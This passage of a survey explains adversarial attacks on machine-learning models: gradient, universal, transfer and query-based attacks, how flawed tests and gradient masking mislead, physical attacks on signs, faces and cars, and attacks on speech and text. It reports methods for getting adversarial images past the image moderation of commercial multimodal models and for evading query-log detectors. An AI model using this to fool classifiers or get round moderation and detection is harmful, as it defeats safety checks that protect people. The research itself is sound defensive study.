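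Carlini and Wagner also built an L-infinity version of their attack and compared it with the fast gradient sign method and its iterative version. When any wrong label counted as success, all three attacks fooled the model on every ImageNet photograph tested, with a change of about one brightness step. When the target was a random label, the fast gradient sign method succeeded on only 2% of the photographs, even with no limit on the size of the change. The iterative version succeeded on 99% and Carlini and Wagner's attack on 100%. A single step is therefore often enough to cause a misclassification, but reaching a particular class among a thousand usually takes an iterative search.

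### One perturbation for many images

All these attacks compute a new perturbation for every image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single perturbation v that works on most images. It has to meet two conditions:

- ‖v‖ ≤ ξ, so the perturbation stays within a budget (here called ξ);
- C(x + v) ≠ C(x) for at least a share 1 − δ of ordinary images, where δ is the share of failures the attacker will accept.

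Their algorithm begins with v = 0 and goes through a set of images one by one. If adding v already changes the label of an image, it moves on. Otherwise it computes the smallest extra change that would push this image over the boundary, adds that to v, and projects v back into the budget. It repeats this over the whole set until v changes enough labels.

The group computed one such perturbation for each of six networks, using 10,000 ImageNet training pictures and a limit of 10 brightness steps. The perturbations changed between 78% and 94% of the labels on 50,000 pictures not used in the computation. These figures include pictures that the network had already labelled wrongly, so they slightly misstate how many correct labels the attack spoiled. A perturbation computed from only 500 training pictures, fewer than one per class, still changed over 30% of the labels on GoogLeNet. Many of the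 altered pictures received the same few labels, and the group suspected that these labels cover unusually large regions of the space of images.

The perturbations also transferred to other networks. The one computed for VGG-19 changed more than 53% of the labels on each of the other five networks, and the lowest rate for any pair of networks was 39%. An attacker could therefore do the heavy computation once, on their own network, and then add the same pattern to every picture. After the group trained one network further on a mixture of clean and perturbed pictures, a newly computed perturbation still changed 76% of its labels, down from 94%.

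Later methods need even less data. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) reports that Khrulkov and Oseledets used only 64 images. The paper's own method uses no images from the validation set and makes one perturbation per class, which an attacker can add to any image to keep the network from predicting that class.

### What the methods cost and miss

| Method | Looks for | Gradient computations per image | Main gap |
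|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | High loss within a budget | 1 | Errors that a single straight step does not reach |
| PGD | Highest loss within a budget | 40 to 2,000 in the digit tests of Mądry and colleagues | The smallest sufficient change |
| Carlini and Wagner | Smallest change that gives a chosen label | Up to 200,000 in their comparison of objectives | Speed |
| Universal perturbation | One change that works on most images | None for a new image | Images that need a change of their own |

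Carlini and Wagner report that their attacks are 10 to 100 times slower than most earlier ones, though no attack took more than a few minutes per image. That running time is an obstacle for researchers who want to test a model on thousands of images or generate new attacks at every step of training, but not for an attacker altering a single picture.

Comparisons between attacks are hard to trust when each research group picks its own settings. Cinà and colleagues therefore allowed every program at most 2,000 passes through the network per image, counting forward and backward passes separately. They scored each program by how close its perturbations came to the smallest that any program found, with 100% meaning that it always matched the best. On CIFAR-10 with the L-infinity norm, the fast gradient sign method scored 63%, the repeated version without random starts 95%, and Auto-PGD 97.5%.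 The fast gradient sign method was about 90 times faster than Auto-PGD. The L-infinity version of the Carlini and Wagner attack scored only 62.5% and took three times as long as Auto-PGD. The cap probably explains much of the low score, because the attack normally runs thousands of steps for each value of c it tries.

No program scored 100% overall. On some images, each of them missed a smaller perturbation that another one found.

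### Why a failed attack proves nothing

An adversarial example proves that the model fails on that image within the budget. A failed search shows only that one procedure, with one set of settings, did not find an error. Carlini and Wagner describe attacks as giving an upper bound on a model's robustness, and the bound from a weak attack may be far too high. A two-class linear model is an exception because the sign method computes the worst case exactly, so if it finds no error, none exists within the budget.

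Shaham, Yamada and Negahban reported 70% accuracy for a network whose attacker could change every pixel by up to 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Mądry and colleagues point out that this result has to be wrong. An attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can recover the label from that. The test had used only the fast gradient sign method, which does not produce that grey image.

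Stronger attacks also fail when their settings are poorly chosen. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) attacked a small neural network that detects phishing addresses and averaged its accuracy over budgets from 0 to 0.3. The average was 0.61 under the fast gradient sign method and 0.73 under PGD, which made the single-step attack look stronger. But PGD took ten steps of 0.01, so it could move an input by at most 0.1, a third of the largest budget. By testing other step sizes, they traced the anomaly to this setting. They ran each test only once, but the arithmetic shows that PGD could not fully use budgets above 0.1.

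Software defaults can have the same effect. Cinà and colleagues ran two implementations of Auto-PGD on ImageNet models. The original code scored 39% and the other implementation scored 97%. The two used different loss functions by default. They also found programming errors in several attack libraries.

A model can also stop an attack without being robust. Defensive distillation, which trains a network on the softened probabilities produced by an earlier network, had cut the success rate of known attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner found that it made the network's scores roughly a hundred times larger. This pushed the probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the computer rounded the gradients to zero, leaving the attacks no direction to follow. Researchers call this gradient masking. In Carlini and Wagner's first paper on distillation, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial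 Examples* (2016), shrinking the scores again and making two other minor changes raised an old attack's success rate to 96.4%. Their new attack succeeded every time, although it needed larger changes than on undefended networks, with an average L2 norm of 2.2 against 1.76 on digits and 0.60 against 0.33 on CIFAR-10. The fast gradient sign method kept failing even after they shrank the scores, and they could not explain why.

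Because final accuracy can be misleading, some researchers record the whole path of an attack. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) did this for PGD on three copies of a small network that classifies pictures of clothing. One was trained normally, and the other two were trained on attacks with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. For 3,000 correctly classified pictures per network, he recorded the loss at each of 20 steps, how much the gradient's direction changed between steps, and the step at which the network first misclassified the picture.

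His main conclusion is that the loss along the path is a poor guide to robustness, because the two attack-trained networks ended at similar average losses, 0.39 and 0.44, but had robust accuracies of 8% and 68%. However, he measured the losses at a budget of 0.1 and the accuracies at 0.2. At 0.1, the accuracies were 73% and 75%, so similar losses are to be expected. He also claims that the step of first failure clearly separates the two networks. This is hard to reconcile with his figures, which imply that about 85% of the correctly classified pictures survive the attack on one network and 89% on the other.

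Two of his measurements are more useful. The accuracy of the network trained at 0.1 dropped from 73% to 8% when the attacker's budget doubled, so robust accuracy at one budget is a poor indication of robust accuracy at another. On the network trained at 0.2, gradients at successive early steps had an average similarity of only 0.20, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. A direction that raises that network's loss at the start is therefore a poor guide one short step later, and an attack that never recomputes it will make the network look stronger than it is.

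## Attacking a model whose weights are hidden

Gradient attacks need the model's weights, but commercial systems keep those secret and return only labels, scores or text. An attacker without the weights can compute the attack on a substitute model and hope that it transfers to the real system. The attacker can also query the real system many times and infer from its replies which changes to the input help.

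### Training a substitute

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, attacked a digit classifier on the servers of MetaMind, a company that trained networks automatically on data its customers uploaded. They uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits and got a network with 94.97% accuracy, which returned only a label for each image. They then played an attacker who has neither the weights nor the training data:

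1. Write each digit ten times by hand and have MetaMind's network label these 100 images.
2. Train a substitute on the labelled images.
3. Copy every image and shift each pixel of the copy by 0.1, up or down according to the sign of the substitute's slope. The new images lie in the directions where the substitute's output changes fastest.
4. Have MetaMind's network label the copies, retrain the substitute and repeat.

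The collection doubles each round and reaches 6,400 images after six. The substitute classified only 67% of MNIST test digits correctly. MetaMind's network still misclassified 78.72% of the digits that the group altered by running the fast gradient sign method on the substitute with a budget of 0.3. A second substitute, which started from 150 MNIST test images, raised this to 84.24%. The budget is large, and both figures include the roughly 5% of digits that the network would have got wrong anyway. When the group replaced step 3 with random-noise queries, the substitute learned nothing useful.

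A substitute doesn't have to be very accurate. On traffic signs, a substitute with 60% accuracy produced attacks that transferred at least as well as those from two substitutes with about 71%. Substitutes also don't have to be neural networks. Using logistic regression, a linear method, Papernot and colleagues caused error rates of 96.19% on a model hosted by Amazon and 88.94% on one hosted by Google. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that neural networks and logistic regression can both substitute for every type of classifier it covers except decision trees.

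### Why a chosen error transfers less often

Digits are an easy case, with ten labels and little variety. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested attacks on ImageNet, using five networks and 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. Attacks computed on one network caused errors on another in 61% to 95% of cases, depending on the pair. The perturbations were large, with a root-mean-square size of about 23 brightness steps out of 255. Perturbations below 2 steps fooled the network they were made for but transferred poorly.

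When the attack aimed at a particular wrong label, the second network gave that label at most 4% of the time, and stronger perturbations did not help. To find out why, Liu and colleagues mapped the labels that five networks gave across a flat slice of image space around one photograph. The correctly labeled region had nearly the same outline in all five networks, so a change that moves the image out of that region in one network tends to do so in the others. Farther out, the networks gave different wrong labels. No network used more than 21 of the 1,000 labels on the slice, so most target labels could not be reached there. The map covers only one photograph, but it is consistent with the transfer rates. It does not explain why independently trained networks share an outline, which is part of the larger question of why adversarial examples exist.

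The group's remedy was to attack several substitutes at once. If pᵢ is the probability that network i gives to the target label, the attack minimises

−log(α₁p₁ + … + αₖpₖ) + λ × (size of the perturbation)

where the weights αᵢ add up to 1. A perturbation that relies on a quirk of one network does little for the others, so the search favours changes that work on all of them. With four substitutes, the fifth network gave the chosen label in 11% to 46% of cases. For attacks that accepted any error, the fifth network's accuracy fell to 6% or less, with weaker perturbations than before.

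Liu and colleagues also submitted their targeted images to Clarifai, a commercial service with its own set of labels. They judged that Clarifai gave irrelevant labels to 76% of the images made with four substitute models, compared with 57% of those made with one. Labels close to the chosen target were rarer, appearing for 18% of the images made with four substitutes and 2% of those made with one.

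Later work used larger ensembles. *Scaling Laws for Black box Adversarial Attacks* (2024) found that success on seven image classifiers rose predictably with the number of substitutes, although results with only a few depended heavily on which ones the attacker picked. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) combined substitutes with a few queries to the victim. With ten substitutes, its attack made the network DenseNet-121 give the chosen label for 98 of 100 images.

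### Transfer to current multimodal models

Multimodal models are language models that also accept images. They answer in free text, so a targeted attack tries to make the model describe one picture as if it were another. The attacker usually uses CLIP as a substitute for the hidden model. CLIP is an openly available network that turns pictures and captions into lists of numbers, and it gives a picture and its matching caption similar lists. The attacker adjusts the first picture until its list resembles the second picture's list.

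Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, used three versions of CLIP as substitutes. Earlier attacks compared only the networks' final outputs, but this one also compares the outputs of several late layers, averages over random crops of the picture, and penalises perturbations that work much better on one substitute than on another. With an L-infinity budget of 16 brightness steps, its average success rate on ten commercial models was 77.1%, with 77.2% on GPT-5.4, 81.6% on Claude 4.6 and 80.9% on Gemini 3.1. The group made each image without querying these models, in about four minutes on one graphics card.

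The criterion for success here is looser than matching one label out of a thousand. The victim model describes both the altered picture and the target picture, a language model rates how similar the descriptions are, and a rating above 0.5 counts as success. The rates can therefore be compared within the study, but not with those of Liu and colleagues. On six of the commercial models, success was 60.0% with one version of CLIP, 81.4% with three and 82.2% with four. It fell to 67.3% when the budget shrank to 12 brightness steps and to 47.7% at 8.

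Nie and colleagues also tested image moderation, where the model decides whether a picture is unsafe. The attack cut the share of unsafe pictures detected by GPT-5.5 from 76.3% to 9.1%, and by Claude Opus 4.8 from 65.7% to 1.0%. More reasoning before the answer was not a reliable defence. In the description task, the attack's success rate on GPT-5.5 was 64% without reasoning and 70% with high reasoning effort.

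Two attacks published in 2025, AnyAttack and COA, had average success rates of 2.1% and 0.6% on the same ten commercial models. A developer who tested a model with only these two would have concluded it was almost immune to attack.

Another weakness of substitutes is that different models rely on different parts of a picture. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) addresses this by covering patches of the picture, asking a multimodal model to describe what is left, and concentrating the perturbation where covering a patch changes the description most. When an open model wrote the descriptions, the attack needed no queries to GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4.6, and its highest success rate against them was 93%. When the victim itself wrote the descriptions, the highest rate was 97%.

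Attacks with more precise goals are harder to transfer. *ADVEDM* (2025) describes attacks that change how a model perceives particular objects in a scene. Their success rates on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 were roughly 20% to 30% lower than in tests where the attacker knew more about the target model.

The clearest failure involves jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports a search across more than 40 models for images that would jailbreak models other than those they were made on. The images transferred only partially, and only between models that started from identical weights. Some differences in training prevented even that. The later attacks had a different goal, which may explain why they succeeded, though neither study tested this directly. Changing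 a model's description of a picture only requires changing the output of its image-processing part, which does a similar job to CLIP. A jailbreak also has to change the behaviour of the language model, and CLIP has no similar component.

### Estimating slopes from scores

An attacker who can query the victim does not have to rely on transfer. If the system returns scores, the attacker can measure a slope by changing one input value slightly in both directions:

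slope ≈ [L(x + h) − L(x − h)] / 2h

In the four-pixel example, raising the top left pixel from 0.60 to 0.61 gives a score of 1.04, and lowering it to 0.59 gives 0.96. Dividing the change in score, 0.08, by the change in pixel value, 0.02, gives exactly the hidden weight, 4. Repeating this for the other three pixels reveals all four weights in a total of eight queries.

The method needs many queries on real images. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so estimating a single gradient with paired differences takes 301,056 queries. Forty steps of projected gradient descent would take about 12 million. *ZOO* (2017) used paired differences but updated the image a few coordinates at a time instead of estimating the whole gradient first. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) reported that earlier targeted attacks on ImageNet classifiers took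 millions of queries.

That paper's own method samples directions. It adds a random pattern u to the whole image, subtracts the same pattern, and compares the two losses. Repeating this for n patterns gives an estimated gradient:

ĝ = (1 / 2σn) × Σ [L(x + σuᵢ) − L(x − σuᵢ)] × uᵢ

where σ sets the strength of the patterns. Patterns that raise the loss count positively and those that lower it count negatively. Fifty patterns cost 100 queries, about 3,000 times fewer than the full measurement. The estimate is rough, but projected gradient descent can work with it. The method produced the first targeted attack on Google Cloud Vision, a service that chose among several thousand labels and returned at most ten of them, with scores whose meaning Google did not explain.

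Other attacks don't estimate a gradient. In *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019) pick a direction at random from a fixed set and either add it to the image or subtract it, using the returned confidence to decide which. Their program is fewer than 20 lines long, and they too used it against Google Cloud Vision.

Square Attack, which Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues introduced in 2019, starts by adding vertical stripes one pixel wide across the image, each at the limit of the L-infinity budget. It then picks a square at a random position, sets each colour channel inside it to the upper or lower limit of the budget, and keeps the change if it lowers the correct label's score relative to the highest-scoring other label. The squares get smaller on a fixed schedule. In a 10,000-query run on a 224 × 224 image, squares that start at 5% of the image's area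 shrink from 50 pixels wide to 3.

In untargeted attacks on ImageNet, where any wrong label counts as success, Square Attack needed on average 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries than the best previous black-box L-infinity attack. Gradient masking does not stop it because it does not use gradients. In some benchmark tests it beat attacks with access to the model's weights, so it is also useful to researchers testing their own defences.

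### Using only the answer

Even if a company withholds the scores, an attacker can succeed with the label alone, as Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) showed in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*. Their Boundary Attack starts from an image that the model already labels differently from the original and moves towards the original, whereas most attacks start from the original and move away until the label changes. The starting image can be random noise for an untargeted attack, but for a targeted attack it must be one that the model gives the chosen label.

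In each round, the attack takes a small random step sideways, at a constant distance from the original image, and then a small step towards it. It keeps a step only if the label is still wrong. It also adjusts the length of the sideways steps so that about half of them succeed, a sign that the boundary is nearly flat at that scale. Over many rounds, the image moves along the boundary until it looks like the original.

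The final perturbations were about as small as those from gradient attacks. On ResNet-50, their median squared size was less than half that of Carlini and Wagner's attack at its default settings, and about a third larger than DeepFool's. Brendel and colleagues also fooled two Clarifai systems, one for brands and one for celebrities.

Most of these steps bring the image only slightly closer, and each requires a query. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) uses the answers more efficiently. At a point on the boundary, it tries small random changes and uses the side each one lands on to estimate the direction that leads away from the correct label. It then moves in that direction and returns to the boundary by binary search, halving the remaining interval with each query. Ten queries locate the crossing to within a thousandth of the starting interval.

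### Query limits and detection

Price, delay and quotas restrict an attacker who depends on queries. Papernot and colleagues used fewer queries by making new images from only a random selection of the existing ones after the first few rounds. If an attacker starts with 100 images, doubles the collection three times and then adds 400 images in each of three more rounds, the total is 2,000, compared with 6,400 if the collection doubled in all six rounds.

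A defender can also look for the attack in the query log, because these methods submit long runs of nearly identical images. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed a detector that stores a compact description of every query and measures how close each new one is to its nearest neighbours in the store. They also introduced "query blinding", a class of attacks designed to evade such detectors. *Blacklight* (2020) found that because the detector cleared its history after every alarm, it caught only a small share of the queries in an attack, and an attacker with many accounts could continue.

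Blacklight, the replacement that paper proposed, cut the success rate of some leading attacks to as low as 0%, according to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023). The 2023 paper also describes similar defences against training substitute models, which apply because Papernot's method also uses images that are small variations on one another.

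Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, then used the rejections to guide an attack. Their attacker first submits test queries to learn how similar two images can be before the system rejects a query, then keeps later queries just different enough to avoid rejection. Adding this strategy to six existing attacks raised their success rates against recent detectors from almost 0% to almost 100% on several datasets.

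A stricter similarity threshold would make this harder, but it would also block more honest users, whose images sometimes resemble each other by chance. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) attributes both problems to any detector that compares queries only in pairs. Analyzing the query log does not help against a pure transfer attack like that of Nie and colleagues, because the first image the victim receives is the finished adversarial image.

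## Attacks on physical objects, speech and text

In the attacks described so far, the attacker sets every pixel of an image file exactly. Someone who wants to fool a camera can only change the scene in front of it, and distance, angle, lighting and sensor noise then affect the pixel values that reach the network. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) lists further obstacles: a camera may not register a very faint change, a printer cannot reproduce every colour, and a person who alters a road sign cannot control the background.

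An attack on the four-pixel classifier can fail when the view changes. The perturbation (−0.15, 0, 0, +0.15) lowers the score from 1.0 to −0.2 and flips the answer. If the camera records the same altered picture mirrored left to right, the score is 0.7 and the answer is correct again. No adversarial perturbation of this classifier works in both views. The two scores always add up to five times the difference in total brightness between the rows, so both can be negative only if the bottom row is brighter, in which case a negative score is correct.

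### Optimising over viewing conditions

Early evidence suggested that real networks might have similar protection. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) describe an earlier experiment in which they filmed altered stop signs outdoors and found that the pattern barely affected a sign detector. They suspected that changes of scale and angle had disrupted the pattern.

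Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, built those changes into the search. Their method, Expectation Over Transformation, looks for an altered version x′ of the original x that makes the target label y* as probable as possible on average over many views:

maximise E[ log P(y* | t(x′)) ] subject to E[ d(t(x′), t(x)) ] < ε

Here t is a random transformation representing one possible view, E is the average over the views the attacker wants to cover, and d is the distance between the altered and original objects as seen in the same view. In practice the group replaced the fixed limit with a penalty, as Carlini and Wagner had done, and maximised the average of log P − λd.

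For a solid object, x is the colour pattern on its surface and t turns that pattern into a picture.

1. Draw a batch of 40 random views, which differ in distance, rotation, lighting and background colour.
2. Compute how the object would look in each.
3. Work out how a small change to each point of the colour pattern would affect the objective, and average the result over the batch.
4. Adjust the pattern and repeat, with at least eight new views in each batch.

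Step 3 is feasible because, for a fixed view, each pixel in the image is a weighted sum of surface colours plus a constant, so its gradient is easy to compute.

The group tested this on ten digital models of objects, with 20 randomly chosen target labels for each. In simulated views, the network gave the target label 83.4% of the time on average, although the rate was much lower for some objects. They then added camera noise and printing errors to the range of transformations and 3D-printed two of the objects, a turtle and a baseball. Of 100 photographs of the turtle, the network labelled 82 "rifle", 2 "turtle" and 16 something else. Of 100 photographs of the baseball, it labelled 59 "espresso" and 10 "baseball". It had classified unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time.

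Real networks therefore lack the four-pixel classifier's protection, at least for these objects and views. But covering a wider range of views generally requires a larger perturbation. The attackers also had the network's weights, and the network only had to choose one label for each photograph.

### Patches, signs and glasses

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, gave up on small changes altogether. They designed a sticker that makes a network report "toaster" wherever it lies in the picture. The patch p maximises

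E[ log P(toaster | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

where A pastes the patch into a picture x at location l after a rotation or rescaling t, and the average covers all three. An attacker can therefore make the patch without knowing the scene. When the group put a printed patch on a table beside a banana, the network VGG16 went from "banana" with 97% confidence to "toaster" with 99%.

They argue that the patch works because a classifier has to choose one label even when a picture contains several things, so it learns to pick the most salient. The patch is more salient to the network than a real toaster, and in their tests it worked far better than a pasted-in photograph of one. The printed patch transferred less well to a third-party recognition app, where it worked only when it filled a large part of the image, although they had not adapted it to the limits of printing.

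Eykholt and colleagues wanted a change that passers-by would take for ordinary vandalism. Their stickers minimise

λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + E[ J(f(x + T(M·δ)), y*) ]

The mask M is 1 where a sticker may go and 0 elsewhere, which keeps the perturbation δ on the sign and lets the attacker shape it like graffiti. NPS penalises colours the printer cannot produce. The last term is the average loss for the target label over many pictures x of the sign, where T rotates and scales the stickers to match the sign in each picture. Some of the pictures were real photographs taken from different distances and angles, because the group thought simulated views would miss some physical effects. To place the stickers, they first searched for changes across the whole sign, favouring few changes, and then put the stickers where those changes were concentrated.

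Black and white stickers on a real stop sign caused a classifier to label it "Speed Limit 45" in all the laboratory images and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. The classifier distinguished 17 kinds of American road sign and had 91% accuracy on ordinary test images.

Lu and colleagues objected that no car uses such a classifier. The other group had cropped its pictures to the sign and shrunk them to 32 × 32 pixels before classifying them. A car needs a detector, which has to find the sign in a full scene and usually draws its box slightly off, so the pattern reaches the labelling stage at varying positions and scales. Lu and colleagues ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the other group's photographs and videos. Both found the altered signs about as well as real ones.

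The objection held for the stop sign but not for detectors in general. Eykholt and colleagues replied that detectors were outside the scope of their paper and that they had since extended the attack to YOLO. Wang, Xie and colleagues later rebuilt three published attacks that hide signs in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), and the attacks succeeded on research models between 60.5% and 98.7% of the time.

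Face recognition gives the attacker steadier conditions, because the camera is close and the face usually points towards it. For *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues printed patterned spectacle frames, which three of them wore in front of a camera. The frames covered about 6.5% of the pixels in the face image, according to the survey *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2020). To design the pattern, the researchers started from a solid colour, such as yellow, and adjusted it over a set of photographs of the wearer so that it would survive small head movements. They also favoured smooth patterns, because these look more natural and cameras record them more reliably.

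All three wearers avoided recognition at least 80% of the time. Impersonating a chosen person was less reliable. One man passed for the actress Milla Jovovich in 87.87% of attempts and a woman passed for a male target in 88%, but another man passed for the actor Clive Owen in only 16.13%. The researchers had the networks' weights, and the networks could recognize at most 143 people, far fewer than many real systems can. Nextgov's *All it Takes to Steal Your Face Is a Special Pair of Glasses* (2016) put the cost at 22 cents a pair. It also reported a 100% success rate against Face++, a commercial service, but for that test the researchers edited the glasses into a photograph instead of wearing them.

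### Commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial recognition system, with altered speed-limit signs that consistently fooled one car in real driving conditions. A result from one car is weak evidence about others. In a study presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Wang and colleagues tested four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. They drove the cars at 5 mph towards altered stop signs and 25 mph signs on a sunny rooftop car park.

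They computed the attacks on two openly available detectors and relied on them transferring to the cars, whose own models are secret. One car recognised both kinds of sign and the others only one, which gave five pairs of car and sign. With three attack methods and two detectors, that made 30 combinations, each run three times. Two combinations hid the stop sign from the same car in every run, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer in the papers that introduced the three methods. One method had fooled a commercial car in its original paper but failed on all four cars here.

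The average understates the risk to that one car, because an attacker can try all six versions and choose the one that works best. Two of them hid a stop sign from the car on every approach. The tests were also limited to three runs per combination, all in sunshine at walking pace.

Wang and colleagues think the low rate may be partly due to how these systems store what they detect. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still reacted as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, while an attack that makes a false sign appear needs to succeed only once. If an attack succeeds independently with probability p at each of n such moments, it hides a sign with probability pⁿ and plants a false one with probability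 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With ten moments, an attack that works half the time hides a sign in 0.1% of approaches and plants one in 99.9%. The real gap is smaller because successive video frames are not independent. Still, the group found that some attacks with reported success rates of 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less when they had to succeed at every moment, even for attackers with access to the model's weights.

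Memory cannot explain the pattern among the four cars, however. The car without memory resisted all six attacks on stop signs, and the car on which two attacks succeeded had memory. The failures are at least as likely to result from differences between the cars' secret models and the substitute models. The calculation also suggests that false signs are the greater danger, but the road tests did not cover them.

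### What attackers have been seen to do

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue that attackers of working systems use simple tactics, and that security practitioners have therefore not prioritised defences against adversarial examples. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or the use of gradients. They want to narrow this gap between research and practice.

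Apruzzese and colleagues also obtained data from a company whose phishing detector uses deep learning. In July 2022 the detector could not classify some 9,000 web pages with confidence and passed them to human experts. Most of the pages that turned out to be phishing were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the other phishing pages, the researchers found decades-old tricks.

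Part of their explanation is that a model is only one component of a larger system. Facebook's spam filter has several layers, and the first ones block attacks at scale, including those that rely on many queries. Few events reach the layer that relies mainly on deep learning, and the system delays its verdict, so a spammer can't easily tell which change helped. The other part is that an attacker who knows phishing well has little reason to spend effort training a substitute network. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a hidden detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

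This evidence has gaps. An incident database contains only attacks that somebody noticed and explained. The phishing sample has a similar bias because it consists of pages for which the detector gave uncertain results, so it excludes any page that the detector classified as harmless with high confidence. Apruzzese and colleagues admit at the end of their presentation that they cannot yet prove the claim in their title.

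Later work has mostly repeated the claim. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed a well-known list of supposedly real cases and noted that academics had carried out some of them without malice, which leaves it unclear who would want to mount such an attack. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites the lack of concrete evidence that a real intruder has used gradients to evade a network monitor. It adds that outsiders cannot query such monitors, and that the most practical attacks are changes that need no knowledge of the model. Neither the road tests nor these papers document a criminal using a computed perturbation against a working system.

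### Speech

A sound recording is a list of numbers, so gradient attacks carry over from images fairly directly. The main difference is that the output is a sentence rather than one label from a fixed list. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, attacked DeepSpeech, a network that divides a recording into 50 frames per second and gives each frame a probability for every letter, a space and a "blank". To produce text, it merges repeated letters and then drops the blanks, so a, a, b, blank, blank, b becomes "abb". Many sequences produce the same sentence, so the probability of a sentence is the sum of their probabilities. The attack raises this probability for any sentence the attacker chooses.

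They measured the perturbation in decibels relative to the original recording, comparing the loudest sample of each. This is the L-infinity norm on a logarithmic scale. The search starts with a high limit on the perturbation's loudness, lowers it each time it finds a solution, and stops when it finds no more.

On 100 recordings with ten wrong target sentences each, the attack produced the exact target every time. The average distortion was −31 decibels, so the perturbation's peak was about a thirty-fifth of the original recording's. Carlini and Wagner compare this to the difference in loudness between a quiet room and a person talking. Distortion ranged from −45 to −15 decibels, and at −15 the perturbation's peak is about a sixth of the recording's. Each extra letter in the target sentence added roughly 0.1 decibels of distortion.

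The same method made DeepSpeech transcribe classical music as speech, with a louder perturbation of −20 decibels on average, and could also remove real speech from the transcript. All these attacks used the network's weights. They fed the audio file directly to the program instead of playing it through a loudspeaker, so they did not include the echoes and background noise that affect a physical attack.

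*Audio Adversarial Examples* (2021), an unrelated paper with the same main title, compared transcription programs with human listeners. Its mildest perturbation raised DeepSpeech's word error rate from 13% to 35% and people's from 7% to 10%. At the strongest setting, people got 77% of the words wrong, so the recording was hard to understand. These attacks caused arbitrary errors, and Carlini and Wagner point out that a misspelt transcript is of little use to an attacker.

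### Text and other discrete inputs

A word, unlike a pixel, cannot be changed by a small amount. A language model converts each word or word fragment into a list of numbers, and an attacker can compute gradients with respect to those numbers, but a small step along the gradient leads to a list that corresponds to no word. The nearest real word may be far away and, like "not", may completely change the meaning of the sentence.

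Attackers can still use the gradient to guide which replacements they try. The GCG attack, best known for finding strings of text that jailbreak language models, works in two stages. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes the attack as first identifying promising positions and values to change, then testing various candidates and keeping the one that best serves the attacker's goal. The paper found that testing more candidates per step brought only limited gains, because the gradient already identifies the important positions. It adds that an attacker could choose the candidates at random, without computing gradients, and otherwise proceed the same way.

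Text and computer programs can't be changed in arbitrarily small steps, so researchers need something other than a norm to limit the change. For text, they may count the edited characters or words, allow the attacker only to add text, or ask people whether the meaning has stayed the same. A changed program must still work. *Comprehensive Survey on Adversarial Examples in Cybersecurity* (Li, 2024) describes attackers who change only parts of a file that never run, such as extra bytes at the end. One attack on Android malware detectors that used only yes-or-no features added features to apps without removing any. It got 63% to 69% of the malicious apps past detectors trained on different mixtures of data.

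In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017), Robin Jia and Percy Liang tested programs that answer questions about a paragraph. They ended each paragraph with an added sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it. One question was which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the paragraph gave the answer, John Elway. After Jia and Liang added a sentence about a quarterback named Jeff Dean, who had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV, the program changed its answer to Jeff Dean.

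To make such sentences, they changed details in the question so that it asked about something else, invented an answer to the new question, and combined the two into a statement. People then corrected the grammar. Across sixteen published systems, the average score, which measures word overlap between the given and correct answers, fell from 75% to 36%. When the attack could add ungrammatical strings of words, the average for four systems fell to 7%.

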